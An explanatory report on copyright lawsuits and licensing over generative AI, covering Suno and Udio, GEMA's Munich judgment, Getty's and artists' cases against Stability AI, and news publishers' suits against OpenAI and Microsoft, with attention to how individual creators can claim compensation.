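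Other large owners have also sued Suno. Round Hill Music, a publisher, sued in August 2026 for damages that it says could exceed $1 billion, and it has said it does not intend to settle. The owners of rights to Elvis Presley's and Eminem's tracks sued in November, according to *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* (Chen, 2026). If an owner refuses to settle, the case may produce a ruling that everyone else can use, whichever side wins.

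### The attempt to see Warner's terms

Universal and Sony sued Suno alongside Warner, which has since settled, and they now want to read Warner's contract with Suno. Suno argues, as part of its fair use defence, that no workable market exists for licensing recordings as training data. Universal and Sony reply that Warner sold Suno such a licence.

Magistrate Judge Paul Levenson, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused their request on 6 April 2026. He considered the deal's relevance "marginal" and thought a settlement reveals little about a market. A company that fears losing in court may pay more than it would in an ordinary negotiation, or accept different terms.

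The labels objected two weeks later, arguing that Warner and Suno could have simply ended the lawsuit but had also signed a licence for future models. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno fights to keep Warner Music settlement terms away from UMG* quotes Suno's reply that disclosing the contract would give its opponents "a strategic blueprint" for bargaining. Suno also argued that the labels could not use the terms to prove damages anyway, because Rule 408 of the federal evidence rules restricts the use of settlements as evidence.

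If rivals could read every settlement, an AI company would hesitate to sign the first one, which would hurt rights holders who wanted to settle early. But secrecy also helps Suno, because it can argue that there is no market for licences while keeping a licence private. The labels proposed a compromise, under which Suno could keep the contract private if it dropped that argument. Complete Music Update asked why the labels needed the contract, since Universal's own licence with Udio is also evidence of a market.

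Because of the refusal, two of the world's largest music companies cannot find out what Suno paid for the same kind of rights they own. An independent songwriter who wants to license her music to Suno doesn't know the price either, and she has no lawsuit through which to request it. Authors negotiating with an AI company, by contrast, can cite the $3,000 a book that Anthropic agreed to pay.

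## Independent musicians and songwriters: class actions and a collecting society

Musicians who own their recordings and songs have no label to bargain with Suno or Udio for them. In the United States, several groups of lawyers are trying to pool these musicians' claims in class actions. In Germany, the collecting society GEMA sued Suno over songs by its members and largely won in July 2026.

### Tony Justice's two lawsuits

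The country singer Anthony Justice, who performs as Tony Justice, also drives a truck full-time. Listeners have streamed his song "Last of the Cowboys" more than eight million times. In June 2025 he and the small record label and music publisher he owns sued Suno in Boston and Udio in New York, and asked to represent other independent artists. His lawyers wrote in *First Amended Complaint* (Ellzey, Montgomery, Delgado and colleagues, 2025) that such artists "remain sidelined, unrepresented, and deprived of a meaningful remedy" while the major labels' suit gets the attention.

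They allege that Suno copied the artists' songs to train its models and that some of its output imitates those songs. They also accuse Suno of stream-ripping. YouTube scrambles the hidden address of each video file with a code that changes often, called a rolling cipher. Stream-ripping programs get around this code to save a permanent copy of the file.

The lawyers propose one class for owners of registered music and another for owners whose music Suno ripped, whether or not they registered it. They argue that the law against breaking digital locks creates a separate right that does not depend on registration. That law allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of breaking a lock. The lawyers describe the unregistered musicians as people who lacked the money, the computer or the internet connection to register.

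The table shows what a musician with three songs could seek if Suno ripped each one once and the court counted each song as one work.

| Musician | For copying and imitation | For stream-ripping |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before Suno copied the songs | $2,250 to $450,000 | $600 to $7,500 |
| Registered afterwards | Provable loss and Suno's profit from the copying | $600 to $7,500 |
| Never registered | Nothing | $600 to $7,500 |
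| Lives outside the United States | Outside the class | Outside the class |

The small sums in the last column can add up to a large total. Suno has admitted training on tens of millions of recordings. If it ripped ten million of them, even the $200 minimum for each would come to $2 billion, more than a third of the company's June 2026 valuation.

The proposed classes combine claims of different strength, a weakness the Anthropic class avoided. The registered class includes late registrants, who cannot collect statutory damages for copying, and the stream-ripping class includes musicians who never registered anything. Justice and his companies hold registrations, so none of the named plaintiffs depends on the stream-ripping claim alone. In a settlement, the named plaintiffs could accept less for stream-ripping in return for more for copying, much as the freelance writers' negotiators could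 with Category C. The Second Circuit's freelance ruling binds the New York court hearing the Udio case, but not the Boston court. The class definition would also include the major labels, since it covers any American owner of registered music.

### What Judge Saylor decided

Suno asked the court to dismiss every claim except the one over copying for training. Judge Dennis Saylor, who is also hearing the labels' case, denied most of the request on 20 August 2026.

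The artists could not point to a Suno track that resembled one of their own songs. Instead, they listed about 100 tracks that resembled other people's songs and cited remarks by Suno's chief executive that its model could reproduce real artists' voices and songs. In his *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2026), Judge Saylor found it plausible that Suno had produced close copies of the artists' songs too. Suno had objected that anyone could use its service to look for such copies. The judge answered that what the artists can generate now is a separate issue from what Suno has ever generated.

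GEMA's staff and lawyers entered 338 prompts to gather evidence on six songs, which is more work than a part-time musician is likely to do for a song that earns her very little. The major labels do not help her with this because, according to Music Business Worldwide, they are not currently claiming that Suno's output infringes their recordings.

On stream-ripping, the artists benefited from a ruling the labels had already won. Suno argued that the rolling cipher controls copying, not access, and so falls outside the law the artists relied on. Judge Saylor had rejected that argument in the labels' case on 18 August. Suno acknowledged in its court papers that the issue was the same in both cases, so two days later Saylor reached the same result for Justice in about a page. In both cases he decided only that the claim was plausible, and he left the question of how the cipher and the ripping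 programs work for later.

The independent artists have also used evidence from larger rights holders. Their complaint cites Suno's admission about tens of millions of recordings, which Suno made in its answer to the labels, and material on stream-ripping that an international trade association of music publishers gave to the magazine *Billboard*. In New York, Sony defeated a similar argument from Udio in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026). Justice's lawyers can cite that ruling in their suit against Udio.

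The judge dismissed one claim, under a Tennessee consumer law that the lawyers said they had cited by mistake. They had meant to allege unfair competition but never asked to amend the complaint. As a result, unregistered musicians in Tennessee lost a claim that did not require registration. Stream-ripping is now the only claim unregistered musicians have left in the case.

Depending on the labels is also risky. Judge Saylor wants to decide fair use in their case soon, and a win for Suno would probably defeat the independent artists' copying claim too, even though the artists would have had no say in how the labels argued it. The labels could also settle first, as Warner did, and leave the artists without a ruling. The stream-ripping claim is safer because Justice's lawyers argue that fair use is no defence to it.

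### Recruiting plaintiffs

Krystle Delgado, one of Justice's lawyers, finds musicians through her YouTube channel and a website. At least 1,300 had signed up by July 2026, according to *Class Action Lawyers Fight for Indie Artists Exploited by Generative AI Training* (Boisvert, 2026). Musicians do not have to sign up to be in a certified class, but the lawyers can draw on the list for witnesses, and for clients in separate suits if the judge refuses certification.

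Boisvert says these suits differ from the labels' in seeking to force Suno and Udio to disclose their training data. This overstates the difference, because Universal and Sony have already seen Suno's data, but an independent singer still has no public list where she can look up her recordings.

Other lawyers are competing to represent the same people. The songwriter David Woulard and other independent artists filed class actions against both companies in Illinois in October 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist's proposed class action against Suno*. Competing suits could let Suno hold a reverse auction, in which it settles with whichever lawyers accept the least.

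In another class action, filed in August 2026, the singer-songwriters Jason Isbell and David Lowery sued Suno over the use of musicians' names and voices, relying on state publicity laws and an Illinois law on biometric data rather than copyright. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reports that The Chicks and 15 others joined in November. The plaintiffs say that even Suno's licensed v6 model responds to artists' names, and that a prompt naming the salsa bandleader Willie Colón produced trombone salsa with his name in the lyrics. Suno replies that its current models turn such names into general musical descriptions.

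These claims depend on a person's identity, so they could help musicians who never registered a song or who signed their copyrights away. Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss because the plaintiffs had filed a new complaint, but has not yet ruled on whether the claims are sound.

### Suno's grants to independent artists

On 25 June 2026, Suno launched Spark, a programme that offers unsigned musicians mentoring, marketing budgets and grants of a few thousand to tens of thousands of dollars. ArtistDirect's *Suno Faces Legal Battle and Industry Backlash While Launching Restrictive Artist Incubator* (2026) reports that Suno pitched it as a way to nurture new talent.

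In the same week, the class action firm Hagens Berman, known for a tobacco settlement it values at $260 billion, joined Justice's suits against Suno and Udio. Its managing partner, Steve Berman, said independent artists "stand to lose the most" from AI, though he was talking about the lawsuits and not the grants.

The criticism of the grants comes from the trade press. Houghton (2026), in *Suno Offers Cash As Formidable Lawyer Joins Artists' Lawsuit*, accused the company of trying to "build a human shield". He listed three terms in the agreement:

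- The artist may never portray Suno or its products in a negative light.
- Suno may use the artist's name, image and likeness in promotion forever.
- The artist may not work with or promote rival AI music companies until 60 days after the programme ends.

Houghton mentions no term that gives up copyright claims, so a musician who took a grant could probably still collect from a class settlement. But the musician could hardly serve as a named plaintiff, since any lawsuit against Suno portrays it in a negative light. Olson thought private rewards could draw people into a group, but Spark's grants could keep them out because the money comes from the company the group is suing.

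Accepting the offer may still make sense for an individual musician. If she has three unregistered songs, she could win at most $7,500 for stream-ripping, before lawyers' fees and probably years from now. A $10,000 grant would be worth more. Her refusal would also do almost nothing for other musicians.

### Why GEMA did not need certification

GEMA is the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers. According to AI Law Wiki's *News GEMA v Suno 2026* (2026), it has more than 100,000 members and represents two million rights holders worldwide. Members sign a standard contract that transfers certain rights to GEMA, which licenses the music to users such as broadcasters and concert venues and pays the members. When someone uses the music without a licence, GEMA can sue as the holder of the rights, without class certification, notices or a fairness hearing. American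 songwriters also have societies, such as ASCAP and BMI, but these license public performance, not the copying at issue in AI training.

GEMA's mandate was open to challenge because its standard contract did not clearly cover AI. Between September 2024 and October 2025, GEMA collected extra agreements from composers and publishers of the six songs in its case, which included "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin" and "Mambo No. 5". The signatories transferred the exclusive right to use the songs in AI systems. GEMA maintained that the standard contract had already transferred this right and that the new agreements only removed doubt.

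Suno attacked the agreements as unfair standard terms. It also argued that other organisations held the online rights and that a third composer of two of the songs, "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", had never signed. GEMA asked for a ban on using all six songs but sought damages for only four, apparently leaving out those two. A society that represents 100,000 people may therefore still have to collect signatures for individual songs.

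### What the Munich court ordered

GEMA's side gave Suno each song's lyrics, title and a musical style such as "70s, Disco", without describing the melody, and Suno produced recognisable versions of the songs. On 31 July, Munich Regional Court I (2026) held that Suno's models contained the songs and that Suno, not the user, was responsible for the output.

The court ordered Suno to stop using the six songs without GEMA's consent, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. For four of the songs, Suno must also disclose what it did with them and what it earned, and pay damages for its use of them in Germany since July 2023. The court has not set the amount of damages. GEMA can enforce the bans before any appeal is over if it puts up security of €150,000 for each ban.

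The judges also banned Suno from copying the songs in the United States for training, but awarded no damages for that copying. They applied American law and rejected the fair use defense. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) explains that they considered the American rulings for Anthropic and Meta different because the authors in those cases had not shown that the output closely resembled their books.

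A single German songwriter could not have used the rule that let the court consider training in the United States. The rule is part of a law on collecting societies and lets them bring all their claims against one infringer in one court. When legislators drafted the original version in the 1960s, they gave the example of a travelling concert organiser who infringed copyright in town after town. The Munich judges extended the rule to infringements abroad and justified it partly on the grounds that collecting societies are specially regulated.

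The judgment was not final when it came out, and Suno told Music Business Worldwide that it was considering an appeal. GEMA's earlier win against OpenAI over song lyrics is already before the Munich appeals court. GEMA said the Suno judgment had "global significance", according to DW's *German court rules that AI music firm violated copyrights* (2026), but American courts do not have to follow it.

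The ruling may help GEMA's less famous members less than its tone suggests. The six songs are hits, and AI models tend to memorise material that appears many times in their training data. Suno is less likely to reproduce a recognisable version of a song it copied once from an obscure channel, and without such output GEMA would lack its main evidence. The bans on model storage also concern versions 3.5 and 4, which Suno has since retired. The ruling may therefore help GEMA most in licence negotiations.

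### How a collecting society divides the money

Collecting societies generally deduct their costs and divide the rest according to use, relying on records such as broadcasters' logs, concert set lists and streaming data. Training an AI model leaves no comparable record of how much each song earned, so a society has to choose another basis for dividing the money.

Suppose a society receives €1 million for training on 100,000 songs. An equal split pays €10 a song, so a member with three songs gets €30. If the society instead divides the money by streams, and 1,000 hits have 80 per cent of the streams, each hit earns €800 and the other songs average about €2, so a member with three of those gets about €6. But an equal split rewards anyone who registers thousands of songs that nobody plays.

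Members who earn more also have more influence over the rules. GEMA reserves full membership for people and companies whose royalties have passed a minimum over several years. Full members vote directly at the general assembly, while delegates represent the other members, who are far more numerous. Critics say this lets successful writers and publishers set the terms for everyone else. GEMA's defenders can answer that the people with the most income at stake should have more say, and that a government office supervises the society.

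Publishers' shares have also caused conflict. In a suit by two musicians, a Berlin appeals court ruled in 2016 that GEMA had wrongly deducted money for publishers from some of the musicians' earnings. Later legislation gave publishers a share of some kinds of income again. The dispute resembles the one over equal splits in the Anthropic settlement, except that GEMA's members can try to change the rules at an assembly.

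### The Swedish licence

The Swedish society STIM has concentrated on licensing. In September 2025 it launched a licence that lets AI companies train on its members' songs in return for fees and a share of the companies' revenue. The first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up. Licensees must use tracking software that estimates which songs influenced each piece of output, so that STIM can pay the writers of those songs.

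If the estimates are good, they solve part of the problem of dividing the money, because a little-known song that shapes a lot of output would earn more than a hit that shapes none. But tracing influence inside an AI model is difficult, and songwriters can't easily check the result. A small start-up's fees will also amount to little when split among tens of thousands of members. STIM needs larger customers, which are the companies best able to wait for a fair use ruling.

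GEMA also sells a licensed dataset called PLAI, which it launched a week before the Munich ruling. The dataset contains about 178,000 sound files and comes with the rights to both the songs and the recordings. Reed Smith reports that GEMA had already signed its first customer.

### Which route reaches more musicians

Justice's proposed classes are broader than GEMA's membership because they include owners of recordings as well as songs, and nobody has to join. His lawyers estimate thousands of members, but the size of Suno's training data suggests far more. The judge may refuse to certify the classes or narrow them to registered owners, which would leave out many of the musicians the suit describes as most vulnerable. If the judge certifies them, most members could expect one payment for past copying.

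GEMA is the better route for a songwriter who wants regular income from AI, because it can license future use and already has a court judgment it can use in negotiations. Songwriters don't need an American copyright registration to use it. It does less for musicians who mainly own recordings, because its members are songwriters and publishers.

Songwriters give up more control through GEMA than in an American class action. A class member who does nothing may lose her past claims, but she keeps her copyright and can still refuse to license Suno. GEMA reads its standard contract to mean that members have given it the exclusive right to make that decision. On that reading, a member could not stop GEMA from licensing her songs to Suno, or strike her own deal, unless she withdrew the rights. European law lets her do that with no more than six months' notice, but she would then have to enforce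 the rights alone.

A collective licence can let individuals choose whether to take part. The music company BMG settled with Suno in August 2026 without suing, and its artists and songwriters can decide whether to opt in. A collecting society could do the same, but each member who did not opt in would leave it with less music to license and less bargaining power over the price.

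## Picture agencies and artists against Stability AI

Photographers often license their pictures through an agency, which finds buyers and keeps part of the fee. An agency with an exclusive licence can also sue people who copy the pictures. Illustrators who sell directly to clients usually have nobody to do this for them.

In January 2023, Getty Images, one of the largest picture agencies in the world, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, the company's model for generating pictures from written descriptions. The same month, three artists filed a proposed class action over the model in San Francisco against Stability and two other companies. Nearly four years later, neither suit has won any money for a photographer or an illustrator over the copying of their work.

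### What Getty claimed in London

Getty accused Stability of taking millions of pictures from its websites to train Stable Diffusion. Stability admitted to using "at least some images" from the sites but did not identify them.

Getty argued that Stability had copied pictures onto computers in Britain during training, and that some of the model's output reproduced parts of particular pictures. It also claimed that bringing the finished model into Britain was itself unlawful. Besides these copyright claims, it sued over its database, and over its trade marks because some generated pictures carried versions of its watermarks.

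Getty owned only some of the pictures. Others belonged to photographers and other contributors, probably more than 50,000 of them, who had given Getty exclusive licences over several decades. Under English law the copyright owner and the exclusive licensee can both sue, but neither can go ahead without the other unless a judge agrees. This protects defendants from fighting the same claim twice. Getty therefore had to bring all these contributors into the lawsuit or find a way around the rule.

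### One photographer for 50,000

Getty's solution was to add one contributor to the case to represent the rest. It chose the company of Thomas Barwick, a prominent photographer with many thousands of images and videos on Getty's websites.

An English court rule lets one person sue on behalf of others who have "the same interest" in a claim. The result binds those people even if they didn't agree to the suit or know about it. Unlike the American rule on class actions, the English rule doesn't require anyone to send notices, appoint lawyers for the group or let members opt out.

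The Supreme Court explained the rule in *Lloyd v Google* (2021). Members of the group may want different things, as long as an argument that helps some does not hurt others. Damages are the main obstacle, because each person's loss usually has to be assessed separately. Richard Lloyd, who sued Google on behalf of about four million iPhone users over secret tracking, lost for this reason. He could have asked for a ruling on liability first and left each user to claim damages afterwards, but the first stage would have raised no money to repay the investors funding his case.

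In January 2025 the High Court judge Joanna Smith (2025) refused to let Barwick's company represent the other contributors. She objected mainly to how Getty had defined the group.

The group Getty defined included only owners whose copyright Stability had infringed, so nobody could know who its members were until the trial was over. If Getty lost, the group would have no members. The judgment would then bind none of the 50,000, and Stability could face the same claim again.

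Getty then relied on another part of its definition, which covered contributors whose exclusively licensed work Stability had used for training. Whether Stability had used a contributor's work was a question of fact that did not depend on who won, but nobody outside Stability could answer it. Stability had filtered its training data differently for different versions of the model, so finding a picture on Getty's website did not prove that Stability had trained on it. Getty's own witness said that checking the training data for the contributors' pictures would be practically impossible without significant resources.

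Stability therefore benefited from not disclosing which pictures it used. In the Anthropic case, Judge Alsup could leave out Books3 and rely on the catalogues of two other pirate libraries, but Getty had no such catalogue.

Judge Smith also found that contributors did not share an interest in every claim. For pictures generated from text alone, Getty relied on 17 works. It owned 11 of them, other contributors owned six, and Barwick's company owned none. Whether a generated picture copies a photograph depends on comparing the two, so a ruling on one of the 17 would not have helped a contributor whose picture was not among them.

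On the last day of argument, Getty proposed a simpler group of everyone who had signed certain versions of its contract, so anyone could have checked who belonged to it. The judge wrote that she had "wavered" but refused, because Getty had raised the idea so late and neither side had a workable plan for a trial only about six months away. She accepted that such a group might work in principle.

Getty's lawyers had warned that a refusal would mean copying on this scale "cannot be litigated in the English courts". Judge Smith thought the difficulties could be solved and described another way for Getty to proceed.

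### The promise that let Getty sue alone

English judges can also let a case continue when some people with a right to the same remedy are not parties to it. Getty asked for this as a fallback. Many of its contracts gave it control over lawsuits about the licensed pictures, and it argued that contributors who had signed those contracts could not sue Stability themselves.

Stability was not a party to those contracts and couldn't enforce them. Some versions did not contain the clause. Stability asked Getty to promise to cover its losses if a contributor sued later, and Getty declined, saying the clauses were clear enough to make a promise unnecessary. Judge Smith could not see why Getty would object to making the promise if the clauses were that clear.

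Getty changed its mind within weeks. According to *Getty v Stability AI* (2025), the law firm Freshfields' account of the new order, Getty promised to pay any damages and reasonable legal costs that Stability incurred if it was sued by contributors under the specified contracts. Getty also promised to take reasonable steps to enforce its control over those contributors' claims. The judge then let Getty sue over their pictures without bringing the contributors into the case.

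Contributors gained something from this, since Getty paid for a suit that hardly any of them could have afforded. But both promises protected Stability, and neither obliged Getty to consult contributors before dropping a claim or to share any award with them. Members of an American class action could at least have objected to a settlement.

The solution also depended on contributors having a contract with a company willing to sue, which an illustrator who sells her own work does not have. Outside competition law, which has its own system of collective claims, English courts have been reluctant to let one person sue on behalf of many. Freshfields described the January ruling as the latest in a string of failures since *Lloyd v Google*.

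### What the High Court decided

The trial began in June 2025. Getty dropped much of its case before the trial ended, and Judge Smith ruled on the rest on 4 November in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025).

| Claim | What Getty needed to show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Stability copied the pictures in Britain | Getty dropped it |
| Output | Generated pictures copied a substantial part of particular works | Getty dropped it |
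| Database right | Stability unlawfully extracted material from Getty's database | Fell away with the dropped claims |
| Secondary infringement | The model itself was an "infringing copy" | Getty lost and has appealed |
| Trade marks | Stable Diffusion produced pictures with Getty's or iStock's marks | Getty won in part |

Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains that Getty dropped the training claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. British copyright law covers copying in Britain, but a developer can rent computers anywhere. Getty dropped the output claim after Stability blocked the prompts at issue, according to Lewis Silkin (2025), another law firm. The block was a modest practical gain for Getty, but it did not affect the training.

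Getty claimed secondary infringement to get around the problem of where Stable Diffusion was trained. British law forbids people to import or deal in an article they have reason to believe is an infringing copy. An article made abroad can count as one if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion met this test because Stability could not have trained the model without copying pictures.

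The judge agreed that an "article" could be intangible, such as software. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because its weights, the internal numbers adjusted by training on the pictures, did not store or reproduce them. On her reading, a developer can train a model abroad on unlicensed pictures and offer it in Britain without infringing copyright by importing it, as long as the model contains no copies of them.

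The Munich judges in the Suno case later reached the opposite result about a music model, but in that case listeners could recognise the songs in the model's output. Getty no longer had an output claim by the time Judge Smith ruled, and it did not argue that Stable Diffusion stored its pictures.

Getty's trade mark win was narrow. The judge found that some early versions of the model had generated pictures bearing Getty's or iStock's marks. The win did not help the photographers who contribute pictures, because Getty's companies own the marks.

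Judge Smith also had to examine whether the contributors' licences were truly exclusive. Mondaq, a legal news site, notes that Getty had no standing to sue over pictures it held under non-exclusive licences. Whether the case covered a photographer's pictures could therefore depend on the wording of a licence she had signed years earlier.

### The appeal and the second suit

In December 2025 Judge Smith let Getty appeal on secondary infringement but refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks, according to Popple and Acton (2026). Getty argues that an article can be an infringing copy even if it never contained a copy. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing scheduled for the week of 9 November 2026. The court will not decide whether training in Britain needs a licence, because Getty dropped that claim.

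If Getty wins, the ruling could help British illustrators too, since it would let copyright owners challenge models trained abroad. Illustrators would still have to pay for their own lawsuits, and in England the loser usually pays much of the winner's legal bill as well.

Getty is also suing Stability in the United States. It first sued in Delaware in 2023, then moved its claims to San Francisco in 2025 after a long dispute over whether the Delaware court had jurisdiction over Stability. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025) reports that Judge Trina Thompson ordered the two sides to finish private mediation by 19 October 2026. If they don't settle, a hearing on whether to decide the case without a jury will follow in July 2027 and a trial in January 2028. Where the training took place is less of a problem for Getty in the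 United States, but Stability can argue fair use there.

After the November judgment, Getty said it had spent "millions of pounds to reach this point with only one provider", in a statement quoted by BusinessCloud. It added that even well-resourced companies struggle to protect their work when developers don't have to disclose their training data. Getty was lobbying for disclosure rules, so it had a reason to stress the cost. But the two sides were still arguing over which pictures Stability had used when the trial was months away, which supports Getty's complaint. Getty sued only one developer of image generators, and even an agency that can afford one such suit may be unable to afford many more.

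### The artists' class action

Sarah Andersen, who draws the web comic *Sarah's Scribbles*, filed the San Francisco suit with the artists Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz. They sued Stability, Midjourney (an image generator) and DeviantArt (a website where artists show their work), and asked to represent other artists whose pictures the companies had used. Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI* summarises the first complaint, which included claims over pictures generated "in the style" of particular artists.

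Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the case in October 2023 but let the artists amend their complaint. McKernan and Ortiz lost their copyright claims because they had not registered their work. Andersen had registered hers, so her claim that Stability had copied it for training survived. Fenwick's *Artist’s Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward* notes that this was the first ruling by a federal judge on such a challenge.

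The artists amended their complaint, adding more plaintiffs and a new defendant, Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion. In August 2024 Judge Orrick let their main copyright claims go ahead on two theories. As JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, describes them, the first is that the model is an infringing copy because it contains the artists' works in a transformed form, and the second is that distributing the model amounts to distributing the works. He dismissed some other claims, including one that DeviantArt had broken its contract with its users.

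Getty went through a full trial and lost on a question close to the artists' first theory. Judge Orrick decided only that the artists' theory was plausible, and he will consider whether the model contains the works once both sides have gathered evidence.

The case was once due to go to trial in September 2026. In early 2026 the judge moved the hearing on whether to decide the case without a trial from November 2026 to February 2027, at the artists' request, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). On 28 September he granted the artists another extension, and the hearing is now due on 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). He will consider class certification at the same hearing. The companies plan to oppose certification, according to the *Andersen v Stability AI Joint Case Management Statement*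 (2026).

By then the artists will have waited more than four and a half years to learn whether they can represent anyone else. Copyright owners normally have three years to sue, but the Supreme Court held in *American Pipe* (1974) that a proposed class action pauses the deadline for people in the proposed class. An artist in that class who does nothing can therefore usually still sue alone if certification fails, but someone outside it can't rely on the pause.

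Class certification could fail for much the same reason that Barwick's claim did. Developers trained Stable Diffusion on pictures found through enormous lists of web links, and a link does not show who owns a picture or whether it is registered. If the artists' lawyers model their class on the Anthropic one, they may have to limit it to registered pictures that they can match to the training data. An illustrator who posted hundreds of drawings online without registering them would probably be excluded.

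### Why nobody owns a style

Copyright does not cover styles, for good reason. If Andersen owned round-eyed characters in black and white, other cartoonists would need her permission to draw them, and she might have needed permission from whoever drew them before her. Artists learn by imitation, and if styles could be owned, a large studio could claim a whole genre.

The rule makes output claims difficult. A court compares a generated picture with one existing work and asks whether it copies a substantial part of that work. Suppose an illustrator has published 300 drawings and a client asks an image generator for a new one that could pass for hers. If the picture resembles her work in general but copies none of the 300, her claim fails, even though the client would otherwise have paid her £500.

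In their first complaint, the artists argued that every picture from Stable Diffusion infringed copyright because the model depended on its training pictures. They conceded that no output was likely to closely match any particular training picture, and Judge Orrick doubted that output could infringe without such a resemblance.

Copyright doesn't protect a visual style, such as a way of lighting a car, even for a company with far more money at stake than an illustrator. EVOX Productions, which licenses car photographs, sued Stability, Runway, DeviantArt and Hugging Face over about 104,000 of its pictures. In October 2026 the first three asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it came too late, that training was fair use and that the output copied only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).

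Trade mark law gives a few artists a partial remedy. Midjourney's chief executive published a list of thousands of artists whose styles the company's model could imitate, and Judge Orrick let some of them pursue a claim that this falsely suggested they endorsed the product. Because that claim concerns the use of a name, it would not stop a client who describes a style without naming anyone.

For most illustrators, the training claim is the best response to imitation. If a court holds that a developer needed permission to copy an illustrator's drawings, she can claim for that copying even when the output resembles none of them. If training is fair use, she has almost no legal claim left, even if she loses commissions.

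### Who gets paid when the agency wins

Getty launched its own image generator in 2023, trained only on pictures it had licensed. It told contributors whose work was used in training that they would receive a share of the revenue every year, with part divided equally per picture and part in proportion to what each contributor earned from ordinary licences.

Suppose Getty set aside $10 million, half to be divided equally among the pictures in the training set and half in proportion to contributors' ordinary licence income. With 100 million pictures, each would earn 5 cents. If contributors' licence income totalled $250 million, each dollar of it would bring a further 2 cents. A photographer with 2,000 pictures and $3,000 of licence income would receive $100 plus $60. These numbers are invented, but any fund divided among so many pictures will pay most people little.

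In June 2026 Getty agreed to let OpenAI show its pictures in ChatGPT's search results but not use them for training, according to *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* (Gould, 2026). It has a similar deal with the search company Perplexity. Because displays can be counted, Getty could pay photographers according to how often their pictures are shown. However, the full terms are private, and contributors cannot work out their share from the announcement.

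Whether contributors would share in damages from Stability depends mainly on their contracts. Under copyright law, an English judge who orders an infringer to hand over its profits must divide them fairly between the owner and the exclusive licensee, unless the two have agreed otherwise. Getty could reasonably first deduct its legal costs, which were already in the millions, so a contributor could receive little even from a substantial award.

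### A paid market or fewer generated pictures

Getty can profit from AI if developers pay for its pictures. Gould points out that the display deals bring in licence income without helping OpenAI build a rival to Getty's own generator. Shutterstock, another large agency, has gone further and made deals with OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The two agencies abandoned a planned merger in July 2026.

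If Getty won its case over unlicensed training, its licences and its "commercially safe" generator would become more valuable. A win might also slow down the generators that undercut photographers. But illustrators can lose commissions to a generator trained entirely on licensed pictures just as easily as to one trained on copied pictures, for example when a magazine buys a generated illustration from Getty instead of hiring an illustrator.

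A photographer who earns steady income from Getty may gain on balance from this arrangement. An illustrator who lives on commissions has more reason to want limits on imitation or on the number of generated pictures, neither of which Getty had reason to ask for. The artists in San Francisco come closer to representing her, although, like Getty, they can sue only over particular works.

Gould favours blanket licences through collecting societies such as DACS, which represents visual artists in Britain. In DACS surveys, 96 per cent of visual artists had not agreed to let developers train AI on their pictures, and almost two in three could not tell whether any developer had done so. Their median income in 2024 was £12,500. If a licence brought in £5 million a year for 50,000 artists, each would get about £100 before costs, less than one per cent of that income. That would not make up for losing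 a single £500 commission, but refusing it would probably not save the commission, because clients could still use generators trained on other people's work.

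## News and book publishers against OpenAI and Meta

A newspaper usually owns what its staff write, so it can sue over the articles or license them without their permission. The New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft and licensed its journalism to Amazon. Raw Story, a much smaller news site, sued OpenAI two months after the Times did, but a court did not accept that it could sue until December 2026.

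### The New York Times suit

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in New York on 27 December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build their models. According to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025), it also said that ChatGPT and Microsoft's chatbot reproduced its articles word for word and attributed false information to it. The newspaper sued for copyright infringement, unfair competition, damage to its trade marks and the removal of copyright details such as authors' names. OpenAI replied that the Times had paid someone to exploit a bug with deceptive prompts. The Times called that accusation irrelevant and false.

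In April 2025 a panel of judges sent a dozen similar cases, including a proposed class action by the Authors Guild, to Judge Sidney Stein in New York. That month he dismissed some of the news publishers' claims but kept the main copyright ones. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) let the Daily News group of regional papers and the non-profit Center for Investigative Reporting sue OpenAI for removing copyright details, but found that the Times had not made out the same claim.

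The Times, which reports its spending on AI lawsuits to investors, spent $10.8 million in 2024. TheWrap's *The New York Times Tops 12 Million Subscribers for First Time* reports costs of $2.4 million for the third quarter of 2025, and The New York Times Company (2026) reports $4.2 million for the first quarter of 2026. The Japanese trade site Media Innovation (2026) gives $3.8 million for the third quarter of 2026. These figures add up to $21.2 million, about four times the cost of the songwriters' hypothetical lawsuit, and they leave out several quarters. The Times can afford this, since its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was $121.9 million, about 32 times that quarter's lawsuit costs.

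On 4 September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organisations each asked Judge Stein to decide central questions without a trial. The five are the Times, the Daily News group, the Center for Investigative Reporting, the online magazine The Intercept and the digital publisher Ziff Davis. Together the news organisations are suing over 10.8 million articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

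The two sides disagree about how to count those articles. The publishers want statutory damages for each one, which would come to at least $8.1 billion if all of them qualified. If a court instead counted every hundred articles as one work because they appeared together in an issue, the minimum would fall to $81 million. OpenAI also disputes who owns millions of the articles and whether the owners registered them.

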